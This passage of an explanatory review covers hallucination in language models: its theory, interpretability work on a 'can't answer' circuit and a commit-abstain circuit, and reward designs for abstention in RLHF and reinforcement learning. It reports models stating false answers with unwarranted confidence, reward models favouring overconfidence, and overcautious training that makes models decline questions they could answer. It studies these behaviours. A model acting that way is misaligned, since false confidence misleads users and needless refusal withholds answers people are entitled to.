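The theorem assumes that all the training text is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same mix as the text. Real training breaks all three assumptions, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this should make errors more common. The once-seen result also assumes that the facts are random and independent. Real facts are often less random. A surname, for instance, gives some clue to a person's nationality, so a model can sometimes do better than a blind guess.

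The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as a fact if it could appear in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The original result also dealt only with models writing freely, but the later version added questions and "I don't know" answers.

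The most important assumption for abstention is that δ is small. A program that answered from a stored list of questions and answers, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But its δ would be large, because people who write about an obscure person's birthday generally give the date. People who don't know the date rarely write about it, so ordinary text contains few examples of someone admitting ignorance where an answer would fit. The theorem therefore explains why models start out guessing, but a finished chatbot need not guess, because later training can make its output less like ordinary text.

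Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they controlled. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was smaller than it would be for a perfectly calibrated model, but miscalibration also rose, so the results are consistent with the bound.

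They then trained four small language models on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. For one of them, T5-small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in training. This made the model overconfident about those examples and reduced false statements by about 40%, as the theory predicts when δ grows in the right direction. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. Facts seen only once do seem to increase false statements, but the size of the effect varied too much between models to predict a commercial chatbot's error rate.

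### Familiar names and the "can't answer" circuit

A model that has never seen Mia Holdner's birthday could still detect that her name is unfamiliar. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) is an early study of whether models have this kind of self-knowledge. The researchers asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were true, and trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The models did fairly well at both, though their predictions were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task.

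Later researchers looked for such signals in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training rather than being programmed with them, so even their developers have to work out afterwards what those strategies are.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into many simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicate whether the model recognizes the athlete or film in a question. When they strengthened the pattern for an unknown name, the model refused to answer questions about people it otherwise recognized. When they strengthened the pattern for a known name, it invented details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

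They found these patterns in a model trained only to predict the next word, yet the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat version. Next-word training apparently produced a way to recognize familiar names, and chat training connected it to refusing to answer. This matters for the theorem because a model can lack a fact and still contain a usable sign that it lacks it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A circuit, meaning a group of connected patterns, makes the model decline by default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something familiar activates other patterns that switch this circuit off. The model declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had invented. When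 they artificially added a signal of familiarity, it began to make up an answer, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

This explains one common kind of hallucination. The circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, but the question may be about a detail the model never learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* may contain an example. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave the wrong title, though it named the right university and was one year off on the date. One would expect this from a model trained on a lot of text about a person but not on the fact in question, although nobody traced the circuit in this case.

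### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Familiar names can't explain why a model answers a question when the passage it was given lacks the answer, or when nobody knows the answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied these cases in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable ones were questions that nobody can answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which is missing.

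Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it could write. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and treated all other words as the start of an answer. They then defined the margin as

margin = highest score of any answering word − highest score of any abstaining word.

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. In one example, an unanswerable question gave a margin of +3.25. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the leading answering word was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining word. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

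Nguyen and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and benchmarks. The models therefore carried information about which questions they could not answer, but the margin still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

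The models also leaned toward declining many questions they could have answered:

| Model | Unanswerable, leaned toward answering | Answerable, leaned toward abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% |
| Phi-4 14B | 16% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 9% |
| Average of all ten | 27% | 29% |

These models mainly struggled to tell the two kinds of question apart. On average, they did not favor answering over abstaining. Raising the margin needed to answer would lower the figures in the first column but raise those in the second.

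Some of the 27% may also be reasonable answers. One question labeled unanswerable in the benchmark is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement could. A neurologist might well give the same answer, perhaps with a hedge.

### Early pushes and late corrections

Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that set the margin. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a further block that processes the information at each word. All these components add their output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each component raised or lowered the margin.

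To find the components that matter, they gave each candidate a dial running from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They first trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. The dials of unimportant components move with the pressure. If a dial stays up despite pressure to go down, they call the component commitment-promoting, and if it stays down despite pressure to go up, they call it abstention-promoting. These two groups together make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 5.2% of all components in the median model.

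Contributions pushed toward answering in roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstained. In those cases, the last layers then pushed strongly toward abstaining. When the model wrongly answered, the total push toward answering kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the correction that followed was too small to reverse it. The components that promoted answering also tended to come earlier. By 70% of the way through the layers, they outnumbered the others by about 2.5 to 1 on average, though by only 1.2 to 1 in Gemma 4B.

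The method sorts components by whether they help or hinder the model in telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so its labels can be misleading. It turns a component's dial down when the component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. In a worked example from the paper, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method labels it abstention-promoting, even though it pushes toward answering in both cases.

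Experiments that changed the components only partly supported their labels. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut wrong answers on unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, and tripling the output of the commitment-promoting ones made the models answer more. Both results fit the labels. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. AUROC fell by 0.17, so these components evidently help separate the cases where a model should abstain from those where it should answer.

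Amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold barely changed the rate of wrong answers in most models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from this that the corrective signals are too weak on their own to guarantee abstention. But a threefold increase worked better than a thousandfold one, so weakness can't be the only problem. The evidence is stronger for when the pushes occur than for what role particular components play.

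### Changing a model's confidence

The margin experiments used questions with no available answer. Kumaran and colleagues instead used answerable questions, in the four-option test with a fifth option to abstain. They tested whether a model's confidence has a causal effect on abstention or is only correlated with it.

The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They used the average difference between the model's activations in the two groups as a direction representing confidence. Then, in a technique called activation steering, they added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

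Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. The researchers estimated that about 67% of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence in its options and 26% from changes in how readily it abstained at a given confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention in this model.

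Abstaining more often did not improve Gemma's accuracy much. When it abstained on 7% of the questions, it got 53.7% of the rest right, and when it abstained on two-thirds, it got 59.2% of the rest right. Gemma used its confidence to decide whether to answer, but that confidence only weakly predicted whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.62. A statistical model that used Gemma's activations directly did no better, at 0.59.

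GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had the opposite problem. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used to calibrate it, but it used that confidence poorly when deciding which questions to decline. When it had to answer everything, it got 63.7% right. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Assuming its answers to the questions it still attempted stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined ones right.

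GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. Under the threshold rule, this corresponds to an error penalty of about 3.3, compared with about 0.63 for Gemma. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. This warning seems to have affected GPT-4o more than Gemma.

The wording of an instruction can affect whether a model abstains even more than the threshold it states. In another experiment, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given level. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%.

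### Control or knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, in which the model carries signs that it should abstain but answers anyway. If the information is already in the model, reading it better should improve decisions about when to abstain. To test this, they trained a small classifier to make those decisions using only the outputs of the circuit's components.

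Following the sign of the margin gave the right decision 69.2% of the time, and the classifier raised this to 81.4%. It also cut the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32% to 12.7%. By this measure, in about two-fifths of their bad decisions the models failed to use information they already had. The other three-fifths could come from missing information, information the classifier did not detect, or doubtful labels like the one on the multiple sclerosis question. Part of the classifier's gain probably came from training on the same benchmarks, since the gain fell to 6.9 points on two new ones.

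The claim is strongest for questions that nobody can answer or that lack information about the case, because the experiments covered only those. They did not cover the third kind of ignorance, in which an answer exists but the model hasn't learned it. Nguyen and colleagues say that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions. A clinician who asks a chatbot about an obscure drug interaction may well be asking for a fact the model hasn't learned.

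The evidence for such facts is mixed, since GPT-4o had a usable signal and Gemma mostly didn't. The familiar-name mechanism can mislead, because a model may recognize a drug without having learned its dose in kidney failure. Widely repeated errors are probably even harder to detect. If thousands of web pages contain the same medical myth, next-word training will make the myth as probable as a well-known fact, and the model's confidence may not reveal the error. Better control over when to answer would not help much with these errors. The model would need better training text or an outside source to check.

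These results come mainly from small or older models. Within each family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model usually had the higher AUROC, and their classifier also improved decisions in two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. This gives some reason to expect similar, perhaps stronger, signals in larger models. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence predicted abstention in models as large as DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, but they could test causation only in Gemma, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

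Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them many chances to change course. The margin describes only a model's leaning before its first word. In the small models, the margin gave the wrong prediction in 2.4% of cases, and most of those were replies that began as an answer and then reversed. Reversals may be much more common in models that reason at length, which would make the margin a less reliable predictor of what they finally do.

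## How preference training and reinforcement learning shape the choice to answer

Next-word training leaves a model with a habit of guessing and some signs of what it doesn't know. Developers then use preference training to teach it to write responses that people like, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to teach it to reach final answers that match known correct ones. Both methods have made models much more useful, but in their usual forms neither does much to reward a model for saying "I don't know".

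### How preference training works

Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate example answers so that it follows instructions. Raters then see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

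For each pair of responses, the reward model's training reduces the penalty

−log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that raters prefer the first response. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The penalty is therefore small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the other.

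No term in this formula measures whether a response is true. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Mauritania, and raters prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." Their choice is reasonable because both responses name the right city and the first is shorter. But the reward model may learn to score hedges lower in general, even on questions where the doubt is justified, and the chatbot then learns to leave them out.

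### How raters and reward models score hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedging in four public datasets of raters' choices between responses. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When one response was hedged and the other was plain, raters chose the hedged one 9% less often. They also preferred plain statements to ones with phrases like "I'm certain", so they seem to have disliked hedges rather than liked displays of confidence.

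These gaps are small, and the wording may not explain all of them. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer exam questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the confident ones 53%. If the hedged responses in the collections were also less accurate, raters may have marked them down partly for their errors.

A test of a reward model trained on such data avoids this problem. The researchers gave the model questions about capital cities, with replies that consisted of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the formula above, the gap between plain openings and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference was far weaker, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated it, at least on these artificial replies.

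*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models. The researchers made two copies of a response and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when raters had originally rejected the response. Preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so nobody had taught the reward models this preference directly. Chatbots also gave mostly high confidence scores after preference training, while their earlier versions used more of the scale.

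One of their remedies changes the reward to

r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (q − 0.5),

where r is the response's score without its confidence statement and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1. A response that scores 2 then earns 2.8 with 90% confidence and 1.2 with 10% confidence. For a response that scores 0, high confidence lowers the reward to −0.8 and low confidence raises it to 0.8. Confidence now pays only on responses that the reward model rates above average.

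Their other remedy retrains the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On school maths problems, it reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training. Both remedies still depend on the reward model to distinguish good responses from bad ones, and it can give a persuasive wrong answer a high score.

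Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and neither shows how the reward models behind current chatbots score hedges. A later experiment suggests that preference training does not always reduce outright abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several training methods on four question-answering benchmarks. Without documents to consult, a Llama model abstained on 14.8% of questions before an extra round of preference training and 21.5% after it, but its accuracy fell from 32% to 21%. A Qwen model's abstention rate stayed at about 16%. These results fit the idea that preference training contributes more to models' confident tone, which accuracy-only scoring does not explain, than to their failure to abstain.

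### Why abstention dies out under right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the reward model with a program that scores a final answer 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. An abstention also scores 0, so this is accuracy-only scoring again, but here the score changes the language model directly instead of influencing developers' choices.

In a common version of the method, the model responds to each question several times, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0. If one of eight responses is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is 0.125. Training makes the right response more likely because it earned more than the average. It makes each wrong answer and each abstention less likely, by the same amount, because they all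 earned 0. If no response is right, all eight earn the average and training changes nothing. Training therefore makes abstention less likely on questions the model sometimes gets right, and doesn't reverse this on questions the model always gets wrong.

Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with a right-or-wrong reward on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave it documents to consult. Abstentions fell from 7.7% to 0.2%. Accuracy rose from 48.8% to 60.3% and wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 39.5%, so users who mainly want answers would prefer the trained model. But on the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the trained model gave a wrong answer nearly every time instead of abstaining.

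Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, took about 40,000 maths competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some to be unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, erases one of them, and gives the average of the rest. The rewritten version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

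Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and instructed them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The researchers also tested each model on three sets of unanswerable questions. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the trained model abstained on 1% of the questions or fewer.

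The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Llama's rate rose from 0% to 79%. The smallest model reached only 4%, and did not abstain often until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on most tests of solvable problems fell by 5 points or less, but on one set of competition problems it fell by 3 to 10 points.

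This remedy trains a model to abstain when a problem lacks the information needed to solve it, but not when a solvable problem is too hard for the model. Abstaining is rewarded only if the problem has no answer, so its average reward is the probability that no answer exists. The average reward for answering is the probability of being right. If a problem is certain to have a solution and the model has only a 2% chance of finding it, guessing still has the higher average reward.

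### What developers say they want

The companies' published rules treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) treats calibration as part of honesty and says Claude should acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know.

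A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else is inconsistent with OpenAI's ranking, because it gives declining to answer the same score as a wrong answer. But these documents describe intended behavior, and a company can pursue the same behavior with many different rewards. The ranking also doesn't specify how cautious a model should be. It is consistent with an error penalty of 0.1, under which a model should answer if it is more than 9% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 10, which raises that threshold to 91%.

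### Rewarding abstention more than error

The simplest way to build this ranking into training is a three-way reward, with separate values for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Answering then pays when the probability of being right is greater than

(reward for abstaining − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer).

Wei and colleagues used rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which put the threshold at 50%. In the earlier example, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is now −0.5. The abstentions score above that average, so training makes them more likely. In general, training makes abstentions more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely in the reverse case. The model can therefore learn when to abstain without anyone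 labeling the questions it can't answer.

They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. These are the results for the Llama model on CRAG, again with documents to consult:

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, −0.5 for abstaining | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
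| Three-way, 0 for abstaining | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, 0.5 for abstaining | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the version with 0 for abstaining led to about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Raising the abstention reward to 0.5 led to another 6 fewer right answers, but the number of wrong ones fell by less than 4. Chow's character-reading machines showed the same diminishing return from abstaining more often.

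Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counts as half a point instead, the version trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher than the version trained with 0, at 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how bad an error is, as does the best threshold.

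Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had less success with medical questions in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained two small models on about 8,000 questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a varying amount for abstaining. Each table cell gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained.

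| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

With the highest reward for abstaining, Qwen gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than before training, but also 17 fewer right ones. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, its score (right minus wrong) was 29, below the 38 it had before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain differences of several points, but it can't explain why Granite stopped answering altogether.

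### When training ends in always abstaining

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain how a model can collapse into abstaining on every question. They gave a reward of 1 for success, c for abstaining and 0 for an error, so c is the correctness threshold above which trying earns a higher average reward than abstaining. If a model succeeds less often than c early in training, it can learn to abstain on everything before it learns which questions it can answer. Its sampled responses then contain almost no attempts for training to compare with the abstentions.

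The medical results fit this account. Granite was right on fewer than half the questions before training, and it mostly stopped answering when the threshold reached 50%. Qwen was right on about two-thirds and kept answering even at a threshold of 65%.

Training with a reward for abstaining can also produce a model that never abstains. Before training, Granite replied "I don't know" to only 0.03% of a set of open-ended maths problems, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it to abstain by imitation first, replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell to 26%, but its right answers fell by almost half, to 35%.

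To prevent the collapse, Arora and colleagues had training maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training strongly pushes a model that always abstains to start trying again. One model was trained for five levels of caution, with the level set by a sentence in the prompt, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

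On AIME, a difficult maths competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made errors on 79.1% of problems at the lowest level of caution and 8.9% at the highest, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. In Minesweeper, where the safe choice was to avoid mines without finishing the board, a moderate reward for safety raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to win.

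Under the new objective, a model should still try a problem some of the time when its probability p of solving it on a try is below the threshold c. The objective is highest if the model tries (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, or always if p is at least c. With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, the model should try about 22% of the time, although under the original reward it would do best never to try.

The AIME results are consistent with this. The model was right on at most 21% of problems at the lowest level of caution, and therefore on at most 18% at the highest, where c is 0.8. Its average reward at the highest level was at most 0.76, while abstaining on every problem would have earned 0.8. The training removed most of the errors, but the model still guessed slightly too often given the penalty it was meant to follow.

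### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead always answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 0.99 with 90% confidence and 0.19 with 10% confidence. A wrong answer loses 0.81 with 90% confidence but only 0.01 with 10% confidence.

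One might worry that a model could do well by giving an answer it knows is wrong, with zero confidence. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when q, the probability it states, equals p, the true probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong and higher for answers more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer.

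Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack information. The model trained with the new reward was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. Its confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 (no better than chance).

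The main drawback was that responses grew from 92 to 249 tokens, because the model wrote out an analysis of its own uncertainty. Without that analysis, responses were 113 tokens long and had a calibration error of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

This reward doesn't teach abstention, because a well-calibrated answer never earns less than zero. It trains the model to state a confidence that users can compare with their own threshold, which suits a chatbot whose questions have very different stakes. But on maths problems, Arora and colleagues found that training a model to abstain produced more right answers and fewer errors than training it to state its confidence and then applying a threshold.

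A separate model can also decide whether to answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two approaches using Qwen3-14B. For a set threshold t, the reward was 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One approach trained the model itself with this reward. The other left the model unchanged and trained a selector to judge from the question and the proposed answer whether to show the answer.

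At thresholds of 65% and 85% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions on average, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, showed answers to only 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show which changes to the training helped. Each run used only 504 questions, so a larger run might do better.

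### Over-abstention and new kinds of question

Over-abstention is hard to measure because nobody sees the answer a model would have given. One method counts how often a model declines questions that have answers. This can overstate the problem because the model might have answered some of them wrongly. Another method compares the model's correct answers with those of a version that answers more freely, but training may have changed the content of the answers as well as how often the model gives one.

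R-Tuning, an older method, can cause severe over-abstention. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the Llama model answered each training question 256 times. If it was never right, they relabeled the question "I don't know", and they then trained the model to imitate the labels. After this training on CRAG's factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school maths problems and got 2.4% right. It had got 83.0% right before training, so more than four-fifths of its abstentions must have been on problems it had previously answered correctly.

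The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7% of the same maths problems and got 84.6% right. It had learned to abstain on CRAG, but this did not extend to maths problems it could solve.

After the maths training by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B also abstained on 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 1% after ordinary training. But only their maths tests included answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100% on the factual test. The result shows that the training increased abstention outside maths, but not that the model could tell unanswerable factual questions from answerable ones.

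In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained a model on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial price missing. They instructed a fixed copy of the model to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. They then trained the model to behave like this copy without the instruction, using ten rounds of responses to the payphone problem. The study also included answerable questions from several subjects.

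After training on one problem with a missing price, Qwen3-4B's success on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1% across tests that included maths, history and graduate-level science. It wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from zero, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When the researchers included the price in the training problem, the improvement disappeared. One example is unlikely to teach a model to recognize missing information in history and science, so the training seems to have made the model act on an ability it already had, as Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on control would suggest.

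The maths-trained model from Arora and colleagues also became more cautious on AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects including medicine. Its F1 score, which falls if a model abstains too rarely or too often, rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. A standard version of the model scored 0.590.

These successes mostly involve questions with something missing or wrong in them. When the gap is in the model's own knowledge, the question contains no such clue, and the evidence for transfer is weaker. Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error to 0.03 on HotpotQA, but it was 0.21 on six other benchmarks. That was much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but still too high for a user to rely on the stated confidence.

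Faulty grading can also teach a model to be too cautious. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched one of the listed answers. In a sample of 150 responses, 62 had been marked wrong, and a human reviewer judged 40 of those to be correct. The researchers picked the sample by grade and by which filters had shown the answer, so it doesn't give the rate of grading errors for the whole test. A model trained on such grades would learn to underestimate how often its answers are right, and would abstain too much.

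When Terven and colleagues moved their selector from TriviaQA to questions people had typed into Google, it showed answers to 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were marked wrong. The selector still did better than the simpler filter, but at the thresholds they had set, declining every question would have scored higher.

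## What patients, users and employers reward

Raters who compare chatbot responses for preference training rarely see the consequences of a wrong answer. Patients, customers and employers sometimes do, and they decide whom to consult, pay or promote. If they think less of an adviser who admits ignorance, doctors and chatbot companies have a reason to avoid such admissions, whatever exams and training reward.

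### Why checking the answer is not enough

Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, use a mathematical model to explain why experts who care about looking competent avoid admitting ignorance. Some questions are beyond even the best expert, so when an expert says "I don't know", the listener can't tell whether the question was impossible or the expert is weak. Backus and Little had policy advisers in mind, but a patient judging a doctor or a hospital choosing whom to promote faces much the same problem.

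Suppose half of all experts are strong and half are weak, and half of all questions are answerable. Strong experts know the answer to every answerable question and can recognize the unanswerable ones. Weak experts don't know any of the answers and can't tell which questions are answerable. Every question has two possible answers, and a guess has an even chance of being right.

If 50 strong and 50 weak experts are each asked one question and all respond honestly, 25 of the strong experts might give an answer while the other 25 and all the weak ones say "I don't know". A listener can then be sure that an expert who answers is strong, but an expert who says "I don't know" has only a one in three chance of being strong, because 25 of those 75 are. Experts without an answer would therefore look better by making one up, so they would not all stay honest.

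Even if listeners later check whether an answer was right, experts still have a reason to guess. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both show only that the expert didn't know, so either one leaves the listener with a one-in-three estimate that the expert is strong. A lucky guess raises that estimate. As more experts guess, a right answer becomes less impressive, but it still looks better than admitting ignorance. Reputation then works like accuracy-only scoring, which treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

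Now suppose the listener finds out whether the question was answerable, perhaps by asking other specialists. A strong expert with an unanswerable question can safely admit ignorance, because the listener will learn that nobody could have known. Guessing would make the expert look weak, since only a weak expert would claim to know the answer. Weak experts can't tell which kind of question they have, so they have to gamble. In this example, their behavior settles at the point where half of them guess, because guessing and admitting ignorance then work equally well for them.

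The table gives the average probability the listener assigns to the expert being strong. The first two rows assume that everyone else is honest, and the last assumes that half of the weak experts guess.

| What the listener learns later | Strong expert with an unanswerable question | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | admits 33%, guesses 100% | admits 33%, guesses 100% |
| Whether the answer was right | admits 33%, guesses 67% | admits 33%, guesses 67% |
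| Whether the question was answerable | admits 67%, guesses 0% | admits 33%, guesses 33% |

If the listener checks both whether the answer was right and whether the question was answerable, even weak experts gain nothing by guessing, because half of their guesses on answerable questions will be wrong.

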